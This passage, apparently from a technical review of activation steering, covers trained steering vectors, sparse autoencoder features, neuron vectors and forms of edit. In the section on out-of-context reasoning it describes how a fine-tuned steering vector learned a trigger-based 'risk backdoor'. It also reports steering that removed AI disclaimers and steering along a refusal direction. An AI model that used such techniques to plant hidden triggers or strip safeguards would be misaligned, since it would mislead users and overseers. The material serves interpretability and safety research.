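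Wu, Yu and colleagues suspected that BiPO would struggle with more drastic changes, such as making a model bring the Golden Gate Bridge into an answer about programming, which it would otherwise be very unlikely to do. BiPO's loss compares the steered model with the original one, and they argued that this keeps the steered model close to behaviour the original already prefers. Their alternative, reference-free preference steering (RePS), compares the two responses using only the steered model. It divides each response's log probability by the response's length, so that long responses are not at a disadvantage. It also gives the wanted response more weight the less likely the original model was to write it, so training still depends on the original model despite the method's name. For the opposite behaviour, RePS training removes the part of the activation that points along the vector, rather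 than subtracting the vector. With v = (2, 0, 0), for example, the activation (3, 2, 1) becomes (0, 2, 1).

RePS also picks the steering strength at random from a preset list at each training step. Earlier methods trained at a single strength, or at plus and minus one, and researchers had to try other strengths afterwards. Wu, Yu and colleagues report that varying the strength made training much more stable, and they also varied it for the simple objective when comparing that objective with RePS.

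### Rank-1 representation fine-tuning

The probe results for LLaMA 7B showed that a direction that detects a concept well may not steer well, and the reverse is also true. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) introduced ReFT-r1, a method that trains one vector for both detection and steering. ReFT stands for representation fine-tuning, a family of methods that train small edits to activations, and "r1" means that the edit has rank 1, so it can only move an activation along a single direction.

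ReFT-r1 computes a detection score for each token by taking the dot product of its activation with the vector w and setting negative results to zero. During training, it averages the k highest scores in the text, multiplies w by that average, and adds the result to every token's activation. For example, if four tokens score 0, 6, 0 and 4, and k is 2, it adds 5w to each. The loss is the simple one above plus a penalty on the scores outside the top k, which encourages high scores on only a few relevant tokens. When steering, a researcher sets the strength directly.

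Training does not guarantee a better steering vector. In the *AxBench* tests on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, a plain vector trained on the simple objective steered worst of all the methods. Differences of means detected concepts well but steered less well than ReFT-r1. Wu, Yu and colleagues later trained plain vectors on the same objective with varying strengths and carefully tuned settings. At layer 10 of the 2-billion-parameter model, these vectors scored 0.663 on a scale of 0 to 2, against 0.297 for differences of means in *AxBench*. BiPO scored only 0.199 there, while RePS reached 0.756. RePS differs from BiPO in several ways, so the comparison does not show that BiPO scored low because of its tie to the original model.

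### Training on a single example

A single response barely constrains a vector of 4,096 numbers. Many vectors can make that response likely, and some may do nothing else. A vector trained on one example generalises only if training happens to find a direction that the model uses for the wider behaviour.

Dunefsky and Cohan showed in 2025 that gradient descent can find useful steering vectors from a single example, and that some of them carry over to other prompts. Turner, who had led the work on activation addition, and Kurzeja trained a vector for Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, a much larger proprietary model, using one BiPO update on one TruthfulQA question. The vector raised accuracy on other TruthfulQA questions by 10.5 percentage points, while scores on three other benchmarks moved by one point or less. The gain vanished on the next version of Gemini 1.5. Turner and Kurzeja also came to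 doubt the benchmark, because its multiple-choice questions have patterns that a vector could pick up without making the model more truthful. Transfer between questions in the same format is therefore weak evidence that a vector captured the intended behaviour.

### A constant vector as a change of weights

Many steps inside a neural network multiply an input x by a weight matrix W and add a fixed vector b, called a bias. Adding a steering vector v to the result gives

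Wx + b + v = Wx + (b + v)

so a steering vector that applies to every token is the same as a change to the bias. Many current language models have no biases, but a developer could add one and store the steering vector there permanently. Wu, Yu and colleagues compare trained steering vectors to BitFit, a 2022 method that fine-tunes a model's biases and nothing else.

LoRA changes W instead. In its smallest version, rank 1, it adds u(a · x) to the output, where u and a are trained vectors. The direction u is the same for every input, but the strength a · x depends on the incoming activation x. If a · x is about the same for every input, LoRA acts like a constant steering vector.

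This way of looking at weight edits explains a recent result described as "native weight editing". A widely read blog post reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had made Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with 0.8 billion parameters, better at mathematics by writing a program that changed its weights without any training. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the edit amounts to steering along one fixed direction, with a strength that depends linearly on the current activation. Astra had found that the small model tended to get stuck in loops, and computed the direction by contrasting short synthetic texts with and without repetition. Wang, Hsu and colleagues improved the edit further by training a second vector, equivalent to *a* above, that sets the steering strength.

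Most fine-tuning can do more than add a constant vector, because changing the neurons' weights alters their output by a different amount for each token. Adila and Cooper, in *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning*, work out which weight changes an edit to activations could reproduce. An edit chosen freely for each token and added to the neurons' output could reproduce the effect of any change to their weights, but it would miss what fine-tuning changes in the rest of the residual stream. Adila and Cooper estimate that edits at this point cover about 40% to 70% of the change in a layer's output, depending on the layer, and recommend editing the stream after the neurons have added to it.

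### When fine-tuning learns one direction

Whether fine-tuning uses this extra freedom is a separate matter. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that it sometimes does not. Out-of-context reasoning is a model's ability to draw conclusions from its fine-tuning data that no single example states. They studied four tasks from earlier papers, all on Gemma 3 12B:

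| Task | Fine-tuning data | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Risky or safe behaviour | Choices that are always the risky option, or always the safe one | Does the model describe itself as risk-taking or cautious? |
| Locations | Distances and directions from "City 12345" to known cities | Can it name the city and answer questions about it? |
| Functions | Inputs and outputs of a function with a meaningless name | Can it describe the function, for example 3x + 2? |
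| Risk backdoor | Risky choices if a trigger is present, safe ones otherwise | Does it report having a trigger? |

They fine-tuned the neurons' output weights at one layer with rank-64 LoRA, which can push activations in up to 64 independent directions. Then they recorded what LoRA added at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. For the three tasks without a backdoor, the cosines between these 40 additions were nearly always close to 1 or −1, so LoRA was pushing along a single line even on unrelated text. Cosines don't depend on length, so they don't show whether the push was equally strong each time.

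The researchers therefore extracted the shared direction, fixed its length and used it as an ordinary steering vector. On the functions task, this vector worked about as well as LoRA in the early layers, though less consistently and with weaker generalisation. Vectors trained from scratch matched or beat LoRA on all three tasks. For locations and functions, the researchers added the trained vector only at the code name, so the edit was constant but not applied at every token.

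Wang, Engels and colleagues suggest that the original model already represents concepts such as "risky" and uses them in many later computations. Pushing towards such a concept is a simple way to fit the training data, and it also changes the model's answers to questions on topics absent from that data. The vector extracted from the model trained to be safe fits this account, since the tokens it most promoted included "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in several languages. The vectors for the other tasks had no such readable meaning.

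A constant vector added at the last token learned the backdoor task almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind, even though the behaviour depends on a trigger. Attention may explain this, because how much one token draws from another depends on both tokens. A constant change to the last token can make it attend strongly to a trigger if there is one and have little effect otherwise. The effect disappeared when the researchers restored the original model's version of the part of attention that the last token controls, which supports this explanation. But neither LoRA nor the vector passed the out-of-context test for this task.

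These results come from one model and four tasks, and the analysis covers LoRA at a single layer. LoRA at every layer, which is closer to common practice, learned the training data for the locations and functions tasks but almost entirely failed the out-of-context tests for both. The study shows that fine-tuning can reduce to a steering vector, but it doesn't establish how often this happens.

### Are trained vectors less natural?

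Gradient descent can produce any vector that lowers the loss, including one along a direction that ordinary text never activates. Such a vector could control the model without revealing anything about how the model normally represents the behaviour. Wang, Engels and colleagues found some reasons to worry about this. When they repeated training for the same function from different random starting points, the resulting vectors had low cosine similarity to one another. They were also unlike the vector made by subtracting the average activations for the code name from those for the real concept, even though that vector also worked well in early layers. The vectors trained directly on risky and safe choices were somewhat harder to interpret than the ones extracted from LoRA.

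*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, published in November 2026 by Hewitt of Columbia University, uses trained vectors as counterexamples. One of them steers for four different tasks at four strengths. Hewitt anticipates the objection that such vectors are unnatural, and sees no reason to consider averaged vectors, or those from sparse autoencoders, any more natural. Averages in spaces with thousands of dimensions are also odd. For example, the average of 100 perpendicular vectors of length 10 has length 1 and resembles none of them. Hewitt adds that trained vectors steer better while preserving the quality of the text, citing Cao and colleagues, Wu, Yu and colleagues, and a companion note, *Distinguishing Forms from Estimators*. Anyone who thinks the distinction matters should define "natural" precisely and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples.

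According to Hewitt, who partly agrees, a 2026 essay by Africa argues that differences of means should work, partly because they are natural in some sense. One sense is that they come from activations the model produced. Adding a difference of means moves an activation by the typical gap between two kinds of text, while a trained vector is only optimized to reduce the loss. This ties averaged vectors more closely to the model's ordinary processing, but it doesn't guarantee that they will work. The gap may include confounds such as answer length, and adding it at several times its original size can move an activation well outside the range of those used to compute it.

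Hewitt's point about performance also doesn't show that trained vectors are natural, since a vector can steer better precisely because training can use directions the model rarely uses. Even on performance the evidence is mixed. BiPO, one of Hewitt's examples, scored below the earlier *AxBench* figures for averaging in three of the four comparisons on Gemma 2. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026), a literature survey, rated trained vectors higher for generalising to new settings and averaged ones higher for needing less data and computation.

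In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla directly tested whether steering vectors match a model's own features. The study covered 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of Gemma 2 2B, and used sparse autoencoders to break each vector into simpler directions. The feature labelled with the intended concept was among the vector's top 20 features at most 0.4% of the time, no more often than expected by chance. This supports Hewitt's doubts about averaged vectors if the autoencoders found the model's real features and the labels were right.

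## How are features found without labels and used as controls?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns from a model's activations on ordinary text and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each entry in this dictionary is an SAE feature. Researchers work out what each feature responds to only after training, and can then steer with its direction. Averaged and trained steering vectors, by contrast, require researchers to start with a chosen behaviour and examples of it.

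### Learning a dictionary

The method relies on superposition, which works only if few features are present at once. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), this means it may be possible to recover a model's features by finding a set of directions such that every activation is a sum of only a few of them. Olshausen and Field studied the same problem, called sparse dictionary learning, in 1997.

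An SAE has two parts, an encoder and a decoder:

z = f(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

Here x is an activation. The encoder takes the dot product of x with one detecting vector per feature (the rows of E) and adds a bias, and f sets negative results to zero. This gives z, a list of levels, one per feature, most of which are zero. The decoder multiplies each level by that feature's direction (a column of D) and adds everything up, together with a constant vector c. If the directions are d₁, d₂, …, the reconstruction is

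x̂ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Apart from c, this is the sum that the linear representation hypothesis describes. Training adjusts both parts to reduce a loss. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, give the basic version:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + β(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that grows with the total activity of the features, and β sets its strength.

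Suppose the dictionary has three directions in two dimensions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), c is zero, and the activation is (3, 4). The decoder can reconstruct the activation exactly from the first two directions at levels 3 and 4, or from the third alone at level 5. With β = 0.1, the loss is 0.7 for the first solution and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the single feature. Lowering that feature's level to 4.95 makes the reconstruction slightly too short but reduces the loss to 0.4975, so training also leaves a small error in exchange for less activity. A larger β gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction.

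*LangFIR* (Wong, Sajjad and Siddique, 2026) describes two later designs. A TopK SAE keeps the k highest levels and sets the rest to zero, so it doesn't need the second term in the loss. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature and sets any level below it to zero.

None of this guarantees that the dictionary contains the model's own features. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) trained SAEs three times on the same activations from Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter model, changing only the random starting point. Fewer than 2% of the features recurred under a strict test that compared both their detecting vectors and their directions. A penalty on large weights raised this to about 35%, but it also permanently switched off roughly 90% of the dictionary. The features found also depend on the dictionary's size, because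 a larger dictionary often divides a broad feature into several narrower ones, an effect called feature splitting.

### From activating text to a label

After training, a feature is only a direction and a rule for computing its level. To label it, researchers run the model on a large body of text, record the feature's level at every token and collect the passages where it is highest. The label describes what these passages have in common. A dictionary with tens of thousands of features is too large for people to label by hand, so most projects use a procedure that Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023. One language model reads the passages and writes a short description. A second model, given only this description, predicts the feature's level on other texts, and the accuracy of its predictions is the label's score.

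Such a search can only find passages already in the collection. Feng (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, instead trained a language model to write text that strongly activates a given direction. In an experiment with Qwen3.6-27B, the generated text activated 89% of the SAE features held out of training. Anyone can check such an example by running the model on it and measuring the activation, whereas testing a written description requires a second model.

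### Clamping a feature

An SAE never reconstructs an activation perfectly. If e is the error, the true activation is

x = x̂ + e = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + e

Clamping holds one feature at a target level t while the model runs and leaves everything else in this sum as it was, including the error. If the feature's direction is d and its present level is z, the term zd becomes td, so the new activation is

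x′ = x − zd + td = x + (t − z)d

With z = 3 and t = 10, the result is x + 7d. Adding d as a steering vector at strength 7 would produce the same activation.

Unlike ordinary steering, clamping varies in strength from token to token, depending on the feature's current level. A target of 10 adds 10d where the feature is inactive and subtracts 2d where its level is already 12. A target of zero switches the feature off by subtracting zd. Since an SAE feature is inactive on most tokens, clamping it high is usually close to adding a constant vector.

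Switching a feature off in this way differs from removing its direction from the activation. Suppose the feature has level 3 and direction d, and a second feature has level 4. Both directions have length 1, and the cosine between them is 0.31, as for neighbours in the pentagon of toy features. Setting the first feature's target to zero subtracts 3d. Removing the whole direction subtracts (3 + 4 × 0.31)d, or 4.24d, because part of the second feature also lies along d.

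Keeping the error matters because the model uses information that the dictionary misses. Replacing x with x̂ + 7d would steer the model but also delete e. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that, with the SAEs of that time, substituting one SAE's reconstruction at one layer typically made a model predict text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

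Many studies that steer with SAEs add a fixed multiple of d instead of clamping. Jedryszek and Crook, for example, added 5d as the model generated text. This method uses only one column of the decoder, and the encoder only helps researchers choose the feature.

### The early dictionaries

The best-known SAE results date from 2023 and 2024. In October 2023, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied an SAE to a one-layer transformer in *Towards Monosemanticity*, looking for a better unit of analysis than the neuron. Anthropic reported that one neuron in that model was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The SAE split the layer's 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, many of which had a clear theme.

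Eight months later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model now several generations old. The dictionaries had millions of features, including one that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers turned this feature up, the model talked about the bridge. Anthropic briefly released this version to the public as Golden Gate Claude, which made steering familiar far outside the field.

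The bridge feature showed that a feature found without labels could control a large model, but the researchers had chosen it as an example, so it did not show that most features could. Anthropic later ran a more systematic test of 29 features on social bias in *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), which describes the early experiments as qualitative.

Researchers outside Anthropic could not repeat the work on Claude, but in 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models. It was released so that other groups could steer with features without first training their own SAEs. Similar collections followed for Llama and Qwen models, and Gemma Scope 2 covers Gemma 3. Many recent experiments still use the original Gemma Scope, although Gemma 2 is an old model.

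### When the label does not match the effect

*A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (Xie, 2025) shows that searching the labels, the obvious way to pick a dictionary entry to use as a control, can work very badly. Xie tried to make the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters answer in JSON, a data format, or in lowercase letters, without asking for either in the prompt.

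Xie ran the model on prompts with and without the instruction, listed the features most active at the last token, and dropped those in both lists. Three of the remaining features for JSON had labels that mentioned JSON, but the two for lowercase had labels about other things, such as audio and punctuation.

| Goal | Vector added | Answers in the right format |
|---|---|---|
| JSON | First feature with a JSON label | 43.9% |
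| JSON | Second feature with a JSON label | 25.6% |
| JSON | Third feature with a JSON label | 0% |
| JSON | Difference of means | 97.6% |
| Lowercase | First feature with an unrelated label | 91.1% |
| Lowercase | Second feature with an unrelated label | 92.2% |
| Lowercase | Difference of means | 95.6% |

For comparison, asking for lowercase in the prompt worked 80% of the time. Searching the labels for "lowercase" would have missed both features that produced lowercase text.

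The structure of an SAE explains how this can happen. A feature's label describes the texts on which the encoder gives it a high level. Steering uses the feature's decoder direction, and its effect depends on what the later layers do with that direction. Training connects the encoder and decoder only by rewarding them for rebuilding activations, regardless of what those activations make the model write. For example, a feature that is active on opening quotation marks might mainly help the model predict the speech that follows, so increasing it could produce dialogue rather than more quotation marks.

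Arad and colleagues (2025) used this distinction to choose features. They gave each feature an input score for how well it captures a pattern in the text the model reads, and an output score for how clearly it affects what the model writes. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) report in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* that features rarely score high on both. Arad and colleagues found that discarding features with low output scores made SAE steering two to three times as effective. It is therefore worth testing what a feature does before using it, even if its label looks perfect.

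Jedryszek and Crook tested whether features with better label scores are easier to steer with. They picked 300 features of Pythia-70M at random, steered with each on three prompts, and used a judge model to rate whether the output had moved towards the labelled concept. It had in 6.3% of the 900 cases, and the correlation between a feature's label score and its steering success was only 0.06. For the SAE with the weight penalty, success rose to 13.0% and the correlation to 0.14, but these figures leave out 115 of the 300 sampled features because they had no valid description. The model is tiny and every feature was steered at the same strength, so the low success rates may not carry over to larger models or careful tuning. Those limits are less likely to explain the weak correlation, because it compares features within the same setup.

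### Choosing many features at once

Since a concept may be split over several features, many methods combine them. Liu and colleagues describe the usual approach, which resembles a difference of means. The researcher runs the SAE on texts that show a behaviour and texts that don't, scores each feature by how much it differs between the two groups, and keeps the k highest-scoring features. The steering vector is the sum of their directions, weighted by their average levels, with a minus sign for features that belong to the unwanted behaviour.

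Liu and colleagues found that these scores are only a rough guide. On Gemma 2 2B, raising k from 100 to 1,500 helped at first, but success then levelled off or fell. They also built 32 sets that kept the top 50 features and drew another 50 at random from those ranked just below. Some of these sets steered better than the top 100. This is probably due to feature splitting, where one fragment of a concept can score high while another with a similar direction scores low. To correct for this, they start with the highest-scoring features and add others that point in nearly the same directions, at reduced weight.

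They compared these vectors with contrastive activation addition (CAA), the difference of means that needs no SAE. The numbers are success rates in percent:

| Model and task | No steering | CAA | SAE features | SAE features plus neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, sentiment | 38.2 | 45.0 | 59.7 | 62.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, less toxic text | 62.8 | 67.9 | 80.8 | 85.3 |
| Llama 2 7B, conflicting facts | 38.1 | 63.6 | 68.5 | 68.6 |
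| Gemma 2 2B, sentiment | 38.5 | 42.5 | 46.9 | 47.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B, less toxic text | 62.5 | 70.8 | 73.8 | 73.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B, conflicting facts | 41.1 | 60.3 | 58.5 | 59.7 |

The SAE columns use the features whose average levels differed most between the two groups. Steering with these features beat CAA in five of the six rows, by wide margins for Llama and narrow ones for Gemma. Adding neighbours helped less than using the dictionary did. On the Llama sentiment task, the gain came with a drop in measured fluency, from 4.37 with CAA to 3.98. A vector built from a hundred features also loses much of what made SAEs attractive, because a hundred labels are harder to check than one.

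### One feature at several strengths

The standard way to confirm a feature's label is to steer with the feature at one typical strength and see whether the expected behaviour appears. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen argue that this tests only one of many combinations of strength and steering method. They varied the strength, and at each strength they compared a single feature, several features together, and random vectors. Their main model was Qwen3-1.7B, and they repeated the tests on Gemma 2 2B and some of them on Llama 3.1 8B.

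One Qwen feature had a label about the model's disclaimers that it is an AI, but pushing the feature up far enough removed them. Without steering, 87.5% of the answers to questions about the model's identity contained such a disclaimer. At a strength of 500, the model wrote in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, and at 1,000 the disclaimers were gone. (These strengths are less extreme than they look, because activations at that layer had an average length of about 1,577.) A similar Gemma feature produced a collective "we" when the researchers pushed it down. They conclude that the label was right only for a limited range of strengths.

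The evidence for such switches is thin. The Gemma result was clean, but only a minority of the philosophical answers were fully coherent. A planned search through 50 Qwen features found no further coherent example. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen attribute this to the text having already broken down at the strengths where its style changed. The researchers also took two of the three SAEs from base models and applied them to chat-tuned versions. Hewitt's vector is stronger evidence that changing a vector's strength can switch its effect, but it was trained to steer for different tasks at different strengths.

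Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also found a surprising effect when they combined features. They chose three Qwen features with nearly perpendicular directions, labelled as philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder, which have no obvious connection to recipes or instructions for changing a tyre. Suppressing any one of them at a strength of 500 left such texts intact. Suppressing all three at that strength removed the content from the same texts, leaving sentence structures full of placeholder words.

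Some of this damage could come from the size of the edit, since the three vectors together are almost twice as long as one. The researchers therefore compared the combined edit with random vectors that distorted the activations by the same amount. Their detector found placeholder text in 7 of 72 answers with the combined edit and in 6 of 2,400 with random vectors, so the choice of directions mattered. The random vectors still did harm, reducing the variety in the model's vocabulary by about a third. Hewitt reports that two trained vectors each steered the model well for one task, but adding them together steered it towards a third, unrelated task.

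The grid study also showed that automatic checks for broken text can miss degraded answers. These checks usually look for loops and abnormal lengths. In some cells of the grid they found no broken answers, although the variety of words had fallen to a third of its normal level. A study that relies on them could count repetitive, near-empty text as successful steering.

### Neurons as ready-made steering vectors

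A transformer already contains many possible steering vectors, because each of its neurons has a fixed output vector. A researcher can add one of these vectors at every token, whether or not the neuron would have fired there. This requires no dictionary, contrasting prompts or training.

Shone and Dunlap (November 2026) tested this on open models in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons using three kinds of evidence: the passages that activate a neuron most, automated descriptions of it, and the words its output promotes according to the Jacobian lens, a tool for reading internal vectors. The chosen neurons' output vectors steered the models about as well as trained methods did.

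Neurons were less competitive as detectors of harmful text. They generally beat keyword and similarity searches, but usually lost to classifiers trained on labelled examples. The method needs no training, but it does require finding a few useful neurons among hundreds of thousands. Much of that search depends on the neurons' descriptions and the agent that reads them.

Descriptions of neurons can mislead for the same reason as labels of SAE features. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the word "John". It does this in text about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and in text about the Gospel writer John. The name is missing from the automated description of the texts that activate the neuron. From its inputs, the neuron looks like a mixture of computer security and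 scripture, but it promotes the same word in both cases. It does so when its activation is negative, so steering towards "John" would mean subtracting the neuron's stored vector.

Neurons appeared to mix concepts much less when examined through their outputs in this way. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also moved neurons' output vectors to other layers and found that these vectors kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. This suggests that a steering vector taken from one layer can also work at another.

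The website *Neuron Persona Library* covers all 442,368 neurons of Qwen3-8B, without any selection. It records the model's answers to "Who are you?" with each neuron pushed up and then down. Each push started at 1.25 times the length of a typical activation at that layer and was reduced, to no less than half the typical length, if the reply was incoherent. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies (3.9%), the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI, such as "a smallpox virus" when one neuron in layer 7 was pushed up.

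Such replies do not by themselves establish what a neuron normally contributes, so they are not enough to call this the smallpox neuron. The pushes were about as large as the activations themselves, and a random vector of that length might sometimes produce a strange identity too. The library also used a single prompt, and a language model assigned all the categories with no human check. About a third of the replies changed when the researchers altered only how they grouped the runs on the hardware, although clear personas were more stable, with 536 of 580 surviving three such groupings.

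### Do models need untangling?

SAEs became popular because researchers believed that superposition had tangled the neurons. In October 2026 Cammarata called this a misdiagnosis. Much of the early evidence came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata blames flaws in the network's design and weak tools for studying it. When the design was improved in ordinary ways, with size and training data unchanged, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

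Cammarata also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest networks covered broader categories, with one neuron for all cars where a larger network had several for particular kinds. If lack of space caused superposition, those neurons should have combined unrelated things instead. Cammarata also argued that a famous circuit did not hide the concept "car" among neurons for dogs, as it had seemed to, because no later neuron recovered "car" from that combination.

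The evidence for language models is less complete. Bricken and colleagues rated neurons in their one-layer model in 2023, and the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Cammarata's audit of Qwen3-32B left 2% to 4% of cases unexplained, while about 7% had two related functions and the rest had one. The two studies used very different models and tools, so their results do not show whether the models or the tools made the difference.

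In the companion study, Tigges and colleagues give firmer evidence that written descriptions can capture a good deal of what neurons respond to. They switched off individual neurons and then put back activity that a model had simulated from the neurons' descriptions. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage. They also used the descriptions to write texts that made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

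*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply on LessWrong, challenges how far this extends. It points out that Tigges and colleagues based their figures for how few neurons matter on one model. It then measures, for 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, how many neurons per token each model must keep for its prediction error to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons. The test measures how many neurons matter at once, not whether each has a clear meaning. The number is still relevant to steering, because if thousands of neurons contribute to each prediction, one neuron's vector may be only a small part of how the model represents a behaviour.

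Similarly, Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, even though those neurons generally have a readable connection to the fact. If Cammarata is right, the need to change many neurons is the main remaining argument for learned dictionaries. An SAE on the residual stream works on the sum of everything that earlier neurons and attention have added, so it can give one direction to a concept that many components build together.

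Wong and colleagues, for example, found features for individual languages by looking for SAE features of Llama 3.1 8B that were active on every sample sentence in a language. Most of these responded to features of text such as punctuation and spaces, so the researchers discarded any that were also active on random strings of tokens. Typically fewer than five features per language remained, and about 100 sentences were enough to find them. Removing the directions of the top two in each layer made the model much worse at predicting text in that language but hardly affected the others. English was the exception. It had few features of its own, and removing them had almost no effect, perhaps because the model's general concepts are closely tied to English.

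Wong and colleagues then used these features to steer Llama 3.1 8B and the Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters. They gave each model English sentences to translate without naming the target language, and used a steering vector to select one of twelve languages. They scored each method by multiplying the rate of answers in the right language by a measure of translation quality. On average, the SAE vectors beat every other method they tried, including some that need matching sentences in several languages, but the lead over the best competitor was at most 2.7 points. In contrast, *AxBench* found that simple baselines steered better than SAEs, though a 2026 rebuttal disputes this result. Wong and colleagues also cite an earlier benchmark of language steering in which the plain difference of means beat more complex methods.

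## How is an edit applied, and how does it reach the output?

Applying a steering direction also requires choosing the layer, the tokens to edit, the strength of the edit, and its form, such as adding or removing the direction. *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models* (Stoehr, Du and colleagues, 2024) treats every combination of layer, token and component as a separate place to intervene. GPT-2-XL has 48 layers, so a 19-token prompt has 912 such places in the residual stream alone.

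Most studies edit the residual stream at one layer, but they differ in which tokens they edit. Turner and colleagues added their vectors to the first few tokens, Panickssery and colleagues to every token after the user's prompt, and others to all tokens. Editing the prompt's tokens changes how the model processes the request as well as how it answers.

### Forms of edit

Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first measures how positive the text is and the second represents everything else, so the sentiment direction is d = (1, 0). The dot product h · d gives the level of activation h along d. The table shows four edits to a positive activation, (3, 4), and a slightly negative one, (−1, 4).

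| Edit | Formula | (3, 4) becomes | (−1, 4) becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add d at strength 2 | h + αd | (5, 4) | (1, 4) |
| Remove d | h − (h · d)d | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |
| Set the level to 5 | h + (t − h · d)d | (5, 4) | (5, 4) |
| Rotate to 37° from d | r(cos θ d + sin θ e) | (4, 3) | (3.3, 2.5) |

Addition moves both texts' activations by the same amount, so the positive one stays more positive. Removing the direction, also called directional ablation, sets the level along d to zero for both texts, so later layers receive no difference in sentiment along d. Setting both levels to 5 also erases the difference. Setting the level this way is close to clamping an SAE feature, except that clamping uses the level the encoder computes.

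In the rotation formula, e is a second direction perpendicular to d, here (0, 1), and r is the activation's length. A real activation has thousands of numbers, and rotation changes only the part in the plane of d and e. *Angular Steering* (2025) introduced this method and presents addition and removal as special cases. Rotating (3, 4) to 90° removes the sentiment, but it gives (0, 5) instead of the (0, 4) that removal gives, because rotation keeps the length at 5.

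Rotating an activation to a fixed angle discards most of its original information about sentiment. That may explain a poor result in *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026), which tried angles from −90° to 150°. Sycophancy did not change steadily with the angle (rank correlation −0.29). The paper concludes that rotation suits all-or-nothing behaviours such as refusal better than graded ones.

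Keeping the length constant also has a drawback. Rotating (3, 4) to (4, 3) lowers the second number from 4 to 3, which weakens everything other than sentiment. The activation (5, 3.75) has the same angle as (4, 3), but its second number falls only to 3.75. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) compares six methods and recommends controlling both angle and length. According to the paper, the angle determines how strongly the concept is expressed, and the length can determine whether the text is still usable at high strength.

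Stoehr and colleagues tried the simpler method of multiplying activations by a number. Multiplying an attention layer's output by 1.5 strengthens its existing contribution, and multiplying by a negative number reverses it. For the 19-token prompt, this method requires learning 912 numbers, whereas a separate steering vector at each place would require 1,459,200. The two methods worked about equally well on two synthetic tasks. However, multiplication can't introduce a direction that isn't already in the component's output.

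### Edits that depend on the text

A vector added everywhere also changes text that needed no correction. The simplest remedy is to test the prompt first and steer only if it meets some condition. *PatchBench* (2026) describes AlphaSteer, which instead makes the steering vector depend on the prompt. It computes the vector as s = Δh, where h is the prompt's activation and Δ is a trained matrix.

Suppose all harmless prompts produce activations of the form (x, 0). A matrix that reads only the second number returns zero for them, so their activations are unedited. Harmful prompts produce (x, y), and training adjusts the matrix so that its output for them comes close to a refusal direction. In a real model, AlphaSteer uses a large collection of harmless prompts to find directions in which their activations have little or no component. A harmless prompt unlike any in that collection could still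 trigger some steering.

Two methods from April 2026 make the decision separately for each token. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, trained a classifier to separate activations from honest and dishonest answers, and did the same for compassionate and dismissive ones. The classifier supplies a direction d and a boundary m, the level along d at which it is undecided. For a token whose level ρ is below m, the edit is one of these:

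steer to target: h + (s − ρ)d

steer to mirror: h + 2α(m − ρ)d

Tokens above the boundary stay as they are. The target s is the average level of honest answers, plus an adjustable margin. With α = 1, the mirror method moves a token from below the boundary to the same distance above it. The table shows the levels of three tokens when the boundary is 1 and the target is 4.

| Level before | After adding 3 everywhere | Steer to target | Steer to mirror |
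|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

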